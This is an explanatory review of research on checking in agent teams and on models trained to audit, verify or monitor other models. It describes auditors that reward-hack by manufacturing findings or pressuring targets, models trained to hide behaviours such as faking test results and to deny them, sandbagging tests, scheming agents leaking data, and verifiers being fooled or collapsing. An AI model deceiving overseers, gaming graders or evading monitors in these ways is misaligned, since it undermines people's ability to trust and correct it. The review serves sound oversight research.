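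## How benchmarks change the value and form of checking

A design search may keep a checker on one set of tasks and drop it on another. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, by researchers mostly at Stanford University and the company Together AI, ran the same search on two kinds of task, so the results can be compared directly.

### Teams that revise how they work

Each team had three different models. OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 worked on mathematics and physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 worked on knowledge and logic. The search kept the models' weights fixed and changed only the team's strategy, a written plan that sets out who speaks in each phase of a conversation, what they should do and who sees the result. The starting strategy had no special roles. Each member solved the problem alone, read the others' answers over two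 rounds and then voted.

The member with the best score on the practice problems studied the team's transcripts and proposed up to three new strategies in each of six rounds per problem. The team tried each strategy on the problem that had prompted it. If it worked, the team also tried it on five others, and the results guided later proposals. Another copy of the proposing model screened out strategies that contained answers or facts from a particular problem. The researchers then froze a set of ten strategies that together let the team solve as many practice problems as possible. The mathematics set came from only 15 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, and the knowledge set from 25 GPQA questions.

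In one GPQA run, Gemini concluded from the transcripts that the team was losing well-supported claims made by a single member. It proposed a "final auditor" to compare the team's provisional answer with the members' first attempts and restore anything the team had overlooked. The transcripts hid the models' names, and the member Gemini picked as auditor was itself. With the new strategy, the team solved the source problem and all five others, and the strategy was included in the final set. In the gain formula, this auditor mainly reduces f, the share of sound answers that a discussion spoils.

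The researchers published all twenty frozen strategies, and in nearly all of them, members examine one another's reasoning. Eight of the ten knowledge strategies assign Gemini to audit or challenge the others. The mathematics strategies rely more on mutual checking. Two of them appoint a challenger, and two more have the team recheck or discount DeepSeek's work when it keeps diverging from the others'.

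The wording of the strategies raises a doubt about whether auditing emerged on its own, even though nobody rewarded it and the starting strategy had no auditor. Both sets of strategies include an instruction to audit "the reasoning chains step by step" and the sentence "Consensus is not sufficient", although o3-mini led one search and Gemini the other. Two models are unlikely to have written the same wording independently, so both searches probably drew on shared examples. If those examples included audits, some of this checking was "offered", like the Peer Review Agent's.

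### What a second model adds

The researchers then ran the frozen strategies on new problems, with these average scores:

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| One model playing every role | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Three copies of one model | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Full team | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Problems with a right answer among members' separate attempts | 59.0 | 79.6 |
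| Problems with a right answer among the team's candidates | 75.2 | 87.9 |

For the second row, one model carried out every phase of the same strategies, so it did all the same audits on its own work. Its computing budget was about the same as the team's. Using different models raised the score by 8 points in mathematics and physics. In knowledge and logic, it raised the score by 0.7 points, a net difference of one or two questions out of 275.

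The benefit also varied within mathematics. The full team beat the single model by 17.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 2.7 on AIME 2026, and tied it on HMMT, another competition. Three copies of one model did slightly worse on average than one model playing every role, as one would expect if copies tend to make and miss the same errors.

The strategies worked on several benchmarks without further changes. Those learned from AIME 2024 raised the AIME 2025 score from 40.0, achieved by the best team member, to 60.8, and the score on a set of physics problems from 71.1 to 77.2. The team members stayed the same, and some strategies depend on a particular member's habits, so these results don't show that the strategies would suit another team.

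None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the auditors. The starting strategy averaged 54.1 in mathematics and physics and 69.6 in knowledge and logic, but the team ran it only once per problem. With the learned strategies, the team made ten attempts per problem and had a judge choose among them. Some of the improvement must come from the extra attempts.

### Recognising a right answer

The last row of the table shows that the knowledge team produced at least one right answer on 87.9% of problems but gave the right final answer on only 72.8%. It missed about one in six of the problems for which it had produced a right answer, while the mathematics team missed about one in nine.

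The loss happens when the judge chooses among the ten candidates. Each comes with a "certificate", a short written justification. The judge, one of the team's members, must check every certificate for specific defects without solving the problem itself. If several certificates have no defects, it must pick the most common answer among them. A wrong answer can therefore win if the judge can't see a flaw in its certificate, especially if several strategies lead to that answer. Perfect judging would have added 15 points in knowledge and logic, more than twice the team's gain over its best member. But the researchers wrote the judge's instructions themselves and did not use the search to improve them.

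Some errors are much easier to recognise than others. On one AIME problem about sequences, two of the three models included decreasing sequences. Claude pointed out that a sequence starting at 4 and falling by 1 each time would reach 24 only at position −19, which can't exist, and both of the others corrected their answers. In an ordinary debate on a GPQA chemistry question, GPT-4.1 began with the right answer, that the reaction has three products, but gave it up after Gemini wrongly argued that two of them were the same.

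Demonstrability is meant to capture this difference. To measure it, the researchers paired a right certificate with a wrong one for the same problem and asked ten small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which was right. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results for each benchmark, so guessing would score 0.5. They then ranked the eight benchmarks by this score and by how much the team improved on its best member. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

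That is a striking result, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- The three AIME competitions take the top three places in both rankings. Without them, the correlation over the other five benchmarks is 0.60. Leaving out any single benchmark, as the researchers did, never removes more than one of the three.
- Seven of the eight demonstrability scores lie between 0.42 and 0.56, so much of the order rests on small differences. On the physics problems the panel did worse than guessing, and the team still gained 6.1 points.
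- Room for improvement explains much of the same pattern. Ranking the benchmarks by how many problems the best member got wrong gives a correlation of 0.76 with the team's gains.
- If the gain is measured against one model playing every role, the correlation with demonstrability falls to about 0.49. Demonstrability may therefore predict the value of the strategies and the extra attempts better than it predicts the value of a separate checker.

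Nobody changed a benchmark's demonstrability to measure the effect on the team's gain. An experiment could keep the problems the same and delete the intermediate steps from the certificates. If demonstrability matters in the way the researchers suggest, the gain should shrink.

### Review stages that designers imposed

Because a learned strategy has already survived some selection, designs that people fixed in advance can help show what a review stage does when nobody has selected it for the task. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, modelled seven team designs on historical governments and compared them with a single agent. They ran three models in each design on two benchmarks. PinchBench has 23 short tasks that use tools such as calendars and email, and ClaweBench has 104 longer ones.

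The design named after China's Tang dynasty has a planner, a reviewer that approves the plan or sends it back, and six workers that carry out the approved plan in parallel. The "US Federal" design has five review stages, and a rejection at any of them ends the task. Instead of review stages, the "Edo" and "Qin-Han" designs have a monitor that reads the record after each step and can issue warnings or force a decision. Edo has parallel workers, while Qin-Han passes work from one agent to the next.

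| Benchmark and design | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench: single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| PinchBench: Tang (one reviewer) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| PinchBench: US Federal (five reviews) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| PinchBench: Edo (monitor) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| PinchBench: Qin-Han (monitor) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| ClaweBench: single agent | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
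| ClaweBench: Tang (one reviewer) | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| ClaweBench: US Federal (five reviews) | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| ClaweBench: Edo (monitor) | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| ClaweBench: Qin-Han (monitor) | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |

The Tang design raised MiniMax's score on PinchBench by 57 points and lowered Gemini's by 37. MiniMax's gain can't all be credited to the reviewer, because the Edo design, which has no reviewer that can send a plan back, scored only 4.5 points less with MiniMax, about one task's worth. The amount of computing may matter more than either design. MiniMax used about 9,000 tokens per task as a single agent and 92,000 in the Tang design. Gemini used about 240,000 either way, so it got no extra computing from the Tang design.

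The Tang design got stuck when run with Kimi. The reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks hit the 32-step limit without an approval. If every review had the same independent chance of approving a plan, this result would put that chance below 2%. Either Kimi couldn't write a plan that met the standard, or it wouldn't recognise one when reviewing. Fei and colleagues call this a gate loop. A cap on consecutive rejections would stop it, but the design would then go ahead with a plan its reviewer had rejected.

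The loop doesn't explain Gemini's low score. Gemini's Tang runs averaged 5.6 steps, slightly fewer than MiniMax's successful runs, yet 15 of the 23 tasks scored zero. Either the reviewer approved plans that failed later, or something else in the design didn't suit Gemini.

The US Federal design avoids loops, but a false alarm does more damage in it. If five reviewers each independently reject 10% of sound work, only 59% of sound work gets through. The US Federal design was the weakest multi-agent design with MiniMax on both benchmarks. Two other designs used a gentler check, a monitor that can issue a warning without ending the task. They placed second and third with MiniMax on PinchBench and first and second with Gemini. Nobody ran those designs without their monitors, however, so the monitors may not explain the rankings.

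The designs differed much less on ClaweBench than on PinchBench. The gap between the best and worst designs was 8 to 12 points, compared with about 60 on PinchBench, and the Tang design scored within 2.2 points of the single agent with every model. Fei and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of longer tasks outweighs the choice of design. Sample size may also matter, since each score comes from one run and a single PinchBench task is worth over 4 points. Kimi was the weakest model on PinchBench, where it scored zero on 18 tasks as a single agent, but the strongest on ClaweBench, so some of its trouble on PinchBench may have had little to do with the team's design.

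### Checks that fit only the practice tasks

If the best design changes from one benchmark to another, optimising on a fixed set of tasks could produce checks that are useful only for those tasks. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They applied three optimisation methods separately to the same coding agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, using 12 tasks. Then they added 10 new tasks and tested again, with two trials per task. All three authors work at RELAI.ai, which developed one of the methods.

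One of the other methods, GEPA, rewrites the agent's prompt after studying its failures. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, including lessons for three named tasks. One lesson told the agent to check that a particular web page was in a particular folder, because an earlier attempt had failed that test. The check is good for that task but would help with almost no others. The agent's score on the original tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks, it scored 54.5%, against 56.8% for the unoptimised agent. That gap is a single trial out of 44, but the totals imply that the optimised agent passed 7 of the 20 trials on new tasks, while the unoptimised agent passed 10.

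RELAI's method did best overall, with 72.7% on the 22 tasks before any practice on the new ones. It rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this rule filters out narrow tricks. However, Meta Harness, the third method, had no such rule and passed 14 of the 20 new trials, one more than RELAI's method. Its changes were general repairs to the agent's software. With numbers this small, the contrast between general and task-specific changes is better supported than any ranking of the methods.

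RELAI's method also added a check that the agent must complete before it can declare a task finished. This is self-checking rather than oversight. The agent looks for test files and verifier scripts, works out what "a checker will request" and tries that before it stops. GEPA's prompt likewise included an instruction to read the test script first. In both cases, optimisation showed that checking whatever the grader checks raised the score most, and a reward-seeking checker would check the same things.

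### Which features of a benchmark favour checking

The gain formula and these experiments point to five features that affect whether optimisation on a benchmark will favour a checker, and which kind.

Errors have to be visible to both the checker and the grader. Whether the checker can see them depends partly on what it gets to read. *MAS-Loop* (2026) describes a small model trained to judge designs for agent teams. When it saw only the designs, it did no better than larger models without that training, and on one of two benchmarks it did clearly worse. When it could read records of what the teams had done, it matched a larger judge on one benchmark and slightly beat it on the other. Reading the records took about four times as many tokens.

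The workers also need room for improvement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same total number of steps. In one kind of team, a central agent assigns the work and reviews the results. These teams scored 63.1% on financial analysis, where single agents averaged 34.9%, but 28.2% on a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, where single agents averaged 56.8%. Across the study, extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

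That threshold is a rough guide at best. Part of the loss on the planning tasks came from dividing up work unnecessarily, for example by having one agent look up a recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Room for improvement also doesn't guarantee that using several agents will help. On a web-browsing benchmark where single agents averaged only 31.8%, central coordination made almost no difference. HMMT left more room than any other benchmark in the self-organising study, but the full team did no better on it than one model playing every role.

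A benchmark that deducts points for computation makes checking less attractive. The self-organising teams faced no such deduction. Their ten GPQA strategies add up to 112 turns of conversation per question, on top of the members' first answers and the judge's decision. If a right answer earned one point and each turn lost a thousandth of a point, the deductions would more than cancel the team's gain of 7.3 percentage points over its best member. A search under that scoring rule would have to drop most of the audits or reserve them for hard questions. Kim and colleagues imposed a milder version of the same pressure, because each step a team used for coordination left one fewer for the task.

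The more sound work a benchmark contains, the more heavily it penalises false alarms. Suppose an eager checker detects 90% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of sound work, while a cautious one detects 60% and wrongly flags 5%. If half of the work is faulty, the eager checker judges 80% of cases correctly and the cautious one 77.5%. If only a tenth is faulty, the eager checker gets 72% right and the cautious one 91.5%. Optimising for accuracy would favour the eager checker in the first case and the cautious one in the second. A benchmark made up mostly of faulty examples can therefore produce a checker that does badly when supervising competent workers.

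The last feature is the presence of dishonest workers. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, came closest to testing its effect. They trained a coordinator to design a team of agents for each problem, rewarded it for correct answers, and varied the kind of problem. In one kind, the text contained planted false values, each preceded by a warning to verify the information. A single agent without special training usually accepted the false values and scored close to zero. A coordinator trained on such problems scored far better, and in one example it added an agent to moderate between conflicting pieces of information. A coordinator trained only on the other kinds of problem also scored near zero.

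So the content of the training tasks determined whether the coordinator learned to deal with false information. The demonstrability study lacked this kind of intervention. The intervention wasn't perfectly clean, because the problems with planted values also mixed arithmetic with searching for numbers in filler text, and the coordinator trained without them lacked practice at that too. The false values were also part of the question and came with a warning, and none of the workers was trying to mislead the team.

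The same is true of the other benchmarks in these studies, which measure whether a team gets the right answer or finishes the task. The workers often make mistakes but have no hidden aims, so optimisation on these benchmarks selects for error-checking. To select for misconduct-checking, a benchmark would need workers that break rules on some tasks, a grader that lowers the score for a violation even when the final answer is right, and enough honest workers that false accusations would also lower the score substantially.

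## Models trained directly to audit or verify other models

Some researchers have built training environments roughly like this, in which a model is rewarded for finding faults in another model's work or conduct. In the terms used earlier, the resulting checking is "rewarded" rather than emergent. It is still relevant to emergence because it suggests how hard good checking is to learn. If models often learn something else even when rewarded for checking, it would be unwise to rely on good checking appearing as a by-product of other training.

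A weakness of that argument is that rewarding checks directly requires a grader for the checks, which a checker can learn to exploit. Checking that emerges from rewarding correct final answers doesn't need this grader, so it might be harder to fake, though also weaker. Comparing the two would require training the same model both ways.

### Rewarding results and rewarding checks

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, made this comparison with a coding model that fixes bugs and writes a test for each fix. One version earned reward only for correct fixes. Another also earned some reward for tests that caught wrong fixes. To get wrong fixes, the researchers altered the model's fixes, for instance by shifting a boundary value, and kept the altered versions that failed the benchmark's tests. They also used failed fixes from the model's other attempts at the same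 bug. The model lost twice as much reward when its test accepted a wrong fix as when its test rejected a correct one.

Both versions started from the same model and had the same amount of training. The researchers then tested them on faults that they had left out of training:

| Version | Faults fixed at first attempt | Wrong repairs rejected | Right repairs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
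| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 26.8% |
| Reward for right repairs only | 39.6% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 28.5% |
| Reward for right repairs and good tests | 43.0% | 87.4% | 80.0% | 41.7% |

(Precision is the share of accepted repairs that were right.)

Rewarding only results improved the model's checking, but less than the direct reward did. The gain in rejecting wrong repairs was only about a third as large, and the gain in precision about a ninth as large. Even with the direct reward, more than half of the repairs the model accepted were wrong, probably because the test contained far more wrong repairs than right ones.

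The original model's checking was weak because its median test contained no assertions, the statements that make a test fail when the code misbehaves. A test without them couldn't reject anything. After all the training, the median test had 11 assertions.

The model was trained on its own repairs, but its rejection and acceptance figures come from a fixed set that included other systems' repairs. In another experiment, the untrained model wrote the repairs and the trained model only verified them. This raised the share of faults fixed from 31.9% to 36.5%, so the training helped the model check another system's work.

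The trained checker did worse on errors that were less like those in its training. It rejected 91% of alterations of a kind seen in training, 84% of alterations of a kind left out of training, 79% of alterations made by a model that played no part in training, and 74% of natural mistakes by independent systems. Results also varied across other sets of software problems. Reinforcement learning with the direct reward raised precision from 17.5% to 26.8% on SWE-PolyBench, but only from 21.0% to 24.7% on SWE-bench Pro.

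### Training an auditor

Mohsin's checker looks for honest mistakes, whereas Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to look for something closer to misconduct. Their auditor questions a target model over many turns to find behaviour that the target's developers would want to know about. They planted a hidden behaviour in each target by describing it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They trained the auditor from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

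They first tried two "pointwise" rewards, which score one investigation at a time. The first scored how concerning the findings were, using a measure from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and the targets were ordinary production models with nothing planted. The second was an all-or-nothing reward for investigations of targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or narrating conclusions they hadn't established. With the first reward, the auditor ended up pressuring targets to confess, and some of its investigations failed outright. With the second, it became aggressive and manipulative.

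The first failure is easy to explain. A score for how alarming an investigation looks doesn't depend on whether the target would have done anything alarming without the auditor's pressure. The inspection game has the same problem when the checker is rewarded for every accusation. The second failure is more troubling because the researchers knew what each target was hiding, and apparently that still wasn't enough to reward auditors for finding it properly.

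Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and the better one scores higher. This was harder to exploit, possibly because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside an investigation that gathered evidence. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage when models choose among their own solutions to coding and mathematics problems. A model that scores one solution at a time has nothing to compare it with, and often gives high scores to plausible wrong answers. Comparing solutions in pairs raised the accuracy of the final choice by up to 10%.

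Rosu and Wang included targets with no planted behaviour in training, because comparison alone doesn't teach an auditor that some targets have none. They found that including them was necessary to keep false alarms rare. In their best version, these targets made up half of each training batch.

That version improved steadily over three passes through the training data. Its audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model without this training. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Realism, a measure of how lifelike the investigations were, rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the researchers had not optimised it separately. Opus 4.6 scored 13.1 for realism. The trained Haiku roughly matched Opus on a composite of these measures.

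The researchers summarised 81,000 transcripts and grouped them by the auditor's strategy. The best auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario or the framing of a question and comparing the target's replies, instead of pushing for a confession. So the choice of reward affected the auditor's methods as well as its scores, and a small change in the reward determined whether it investigated carefully or bullied the target.

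### Targets that don't confess

A behaviour planted in a system prompt is fairly easy to find, since the target model has a written description of it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a harder set of models for testing auditors, by training 14 behaviours into the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One behaviour is secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is writing code that produces the expected test results without solving the problem, and presenting it as a complete solution.

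The researchers taught each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only example replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions. With four combinations of training for each of the 14 behaviours, there are 56 models.

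Without special training, Haiku 4.5 identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many fragments of text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal the behaviour. Some tools lowered the success rate. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and the rate fell to 22.3% because targets then reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

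Having a useful tool often didn't help, because the investigator didn't use it or didn't follow up on what it showed. In two-thirds of its runs with the basic version of the text-completion tool, Haiku never used it. When the investigator was examining the model that faked test results, another tool pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. These are failures of judgement about how to investigate, and training an auditor is meant to improve that judgement.

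Rosu and Wang report that their auditor's skills transferred to AuditBench's targets, even though it used a different set of software tools there, Claude Code. This is encouraging, because a behaviour in a model's weights differs from an instruction in its prompt. But a high score on AuditBench has limited meaning, because all 56 targets have a hidden behaviour and the investigator may make ten guesses, of which only one has to be right. The benchmark can therefore measure how often an auditor finds a real problem, but not how often it would report a problem in a model that has none.

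Success also depends heavily on how the targets learned the behaviours and how they learned to hide them. Averaged over all the tools, Haiku identified 51.3% of the behaviours taught through documents and hidden with the gentler method, but 22.2% of those taught through conversations and hidden by penalising confessions. Nobody knows which group a model with misconduct nobody trained deliberately would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such a model might be harder to audit than any of theirs, because the narrow training they used tends to leave recognisable traces.

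### Solvers and verifiers that train together

The targets in these experiments don't change while the auditor learns. In practice, the models being checked keep improving, and a fixed checker can fall behind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the verifiers used for training, cites a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. It also concludes that the kind of error matters more than the number. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model being trained can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse.

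Training a verifier together with the model it checks gives the verifier a chance to keep up. Anil and colleagues proposed an early design of this kind, the prover-verifier game, in 2021. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A "prover" writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. A much smaller verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Each round trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes solutions from earlier provers, then trains a new prover against it.

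Half of the verifier's training examples were right and half were wrong, so approving everything would have gained it nothing. Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that the verifier would accept. When the verifier was pretrained with about a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust. The researchers suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out poor training settings.

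When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for right answers, it became more accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution found its work harder to judge. Solutions from the prover-verifier game stayed easy to judge but were somewhat less accurate. Rewarding workers only for results may therefore lower the gain formula's d, the share of their errors that a checker detects. That would make useful checking less likely to emerge.

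#### Paying for the right verdict and the right reason

A mathematical proof has to be judged by its steps, so a known final answer doesn't help to grade it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead used expert scores to train the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians gave proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', so giving 0.5 to a proof that deserved 0 earned half the full reward.

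Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, describe flaws that weren't there and still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore used expert ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a "meta-verifier", which judged whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were as accurate as before. However, both averages came from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly, not more accurate ones.

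When the model that wrote the proofs was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its assessment. A worthless proof could then earn 0.24 if the model rated it as worthless, but nothing if the model rated it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model still earned more for a good proof than for accurately rating a bad one.

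As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof was labeled correct. This process replaced the human experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. It makes the verifier's training cheaper, but if the verifier misses a flaw in every run, the proof can get a wrong label in the verifier's own training data.

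#### Drifting towards approval or rejection

DeepSeek's designers kept the verifier's standard tied to experts for most of the training. Without such an outside standard, a model that both writes and grades answers can easily raise its reward by grading more generously. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse". In its simplest version of this training, where one set of weights did both jobs, the verifier began approving almost everything. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 steps, to well below where it had started.

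Training can also produce a verifier that rejects every solution. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes this happening in training without known answers, where accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The paper's own method avoided this, partly by training the verifier on equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples. It also used a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the improvement.

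Penalties can make a verifier stricter or more lenient. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) penalised accepting a wrong answer more than rejecting a right one. This lowered the verifier's false-positive ratio, but only to about 0.6, so it still accepted many wrong answers.

Expert labels alone don't remove the problem, because experts usually see a biased selection. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs. They had picked proofs that were hard to judge, and most had errors, so a verifier trained only on these would have leaned towards rejection. To balance the data, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that stronger models accepted.

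Before training, the model was too lenient, accepting 95% of valid proofs but also 61% of invalid ones. The finished system ran the trained verifier eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On proofs held out from training, it scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, well above GPT-5.5. The verifier was trained on attempts at the benchmark's own problems, so it may do worse on unfamiliar mathematics.

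Kong and colleagues' results for other models are relevant to emergence because they show that a model can be good at a task but poor at checking it. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs it reviewed. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid ones, but the relationship was not close. Many correct rejections were evidently made for the wrong reasons, since the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12 percentage points across the models when the reason for rejection also had to agree with the experts' analysis.

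#### Results on new problems

Expert graders confirmed that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Both sets of problems were already public when the paper appeared. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but DeepSeek graded those answers with the verifier whose scores had been the model's training reward.

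*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that faced a stricter test, the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its proofs. The system combined three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was the general release. Another was trained on worked examples, including more than 236,000 reviews of proofs. The third was trained to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with a reward much like DeepSeek's but without the part that rewarded accurate self-assessment.

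The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32, as did a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that graded the proofs afterwards. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. An estimate that close is useful, but the agreement between the verifiers and the jury shows that another company's model may repeat the same mistake.

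The researchers also compared the versions as verifiers on 300 proofs, taking the jury's marks as the truth. "Unanimous" means that every judgment had to approve the proof:

| Verifier and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 judgments, unanimous | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, 8 judgments, unanimous | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After worked examples, 8 judgments, unanimous | 4.5% | 69.1% |
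| Both trained versions, 16 judgments, unanimous | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 approve | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The trained versions accepted far fewer incorrect proofs but rejected far more correct ones. Under a looser rule of 12 approvals out of 16, the two trained versions had error rates close to those of the general release. This suggests that training made the verifiers stricter, but not clearly better at distinguishing correct proofs from incorrect ones. The evidence is limited because the margins of error are wide and the researchers chose the proofs partly by the trained versions' own scores.

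This system still needed a strict checker. Accepting a wrong proof ended the search for a better one, while rejecting a correct proof usually only caused a delay, because the system started with 384 attempts per problem and kept the promising ones. A checker would need a different balance between missed errors and false alarms if an engineer had to spend an afternoon on each false alarm.

Repeated checks can also miss errors. On a development set of 30 problems, 20 of them newly written, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of those full marks. One of the other two rested on an invalid step, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Each of the three versions had judged that proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

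### Monitors tuned on invented misconduct

Real examples of AI misconduct are scarcer than expert-graded competition math problems, so researchers usually have to invent examples to train a monitor to detect it. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested how well monitors tuned on invented examples work in a more realistic setting. Their monitors were language models that read a record of an agent's actions, but not its private reasoning, and rated how suspicious the actions were from 1 to 10.

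The researchers defined scheming as deceiving people to pursue a misaligned goal. They used two automated methods to generate 2,000 fictional records from this definition, half of them without scheming. One method had a single model write the whole record, and the other had one model play the agent and another simulate its computer. The test used 7,500 records of agents working with real software, such as banking tools or cloud servers. In half of them, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking account details, and a program confirmed that the agent had succeeded.

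Misconduct should be much rarer in practice. If one record in 1,000 involves scheming, a monitor that flags 1% of honest records will raise about ten false alarms for every real case, even if it catches them all. Storf and colleagues therefore used a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates below 20%. On this scale, random guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

A light search using invented records found monitors that also did well on the realistic test. The researchers tried 15 prompts with each of three models and kept the combination that did best on the invented records. The selected monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the realistic test, depending on which method had produced the invented records.

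Further optimisation rarely helped. The researchers had people refine the best prompts by studying their errors and also used automated tools, including GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that had added overly specific checks to a coding agent. One effort clearly improved the score on the realistic test. The others left it about the same or lowered it, because the new prompts had come to rely on quirks of the invented records.

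A monitor tuned on 1,000 of the realistic records scored 0.81, no better than the monitors tuned on invented ones, so a lack of realism can't fully explain the ceiling on scores. In a small pilot with Kimi K2.6, an open model, choosing a good prompt raised the score by 0.19, and fine-tuning the model's weights added nothing significant. The pilot tested only one model and one training set-up, so more thorough training might do better.

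The monitors had an easier job than the auditors in one respect, because the evidence was already in the record. The harmful acts were also blatant, and the researchers excluded the harmful assignments that the agent had failed to complete, which were about half of them. The scores therefore measure how well monitors detect completed, serious misconduct that somebody had ordered.

### A plan for a general oversight model

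Each of these checkers learned one job from a reward or data set built for that job. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes training a model to answer almost any question about another model's behaviour, such as whether that model has an objective it wouldn't admit to.

The proposed training uses computer programs that run experiments on the "subject" model. One such program tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It has the subject attempt 20 tasks twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. Another model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the unlabelled ones scored more than 1.5 points higher on average. The oversight model would learn to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. If asked to find sandbagging, it would propose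 a kind of task for which the gap should exceed 1.5, and a person could run the program to check.

Transluce would train the model in three stages. The model would first learn from a large collection of these experiments, based partly on published research papers. It would then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and finally train to turn ordinary questions into programs. Transluce plans to increase the scale in steps, testing at each step whether the approach is on track, and has promised regular updates.

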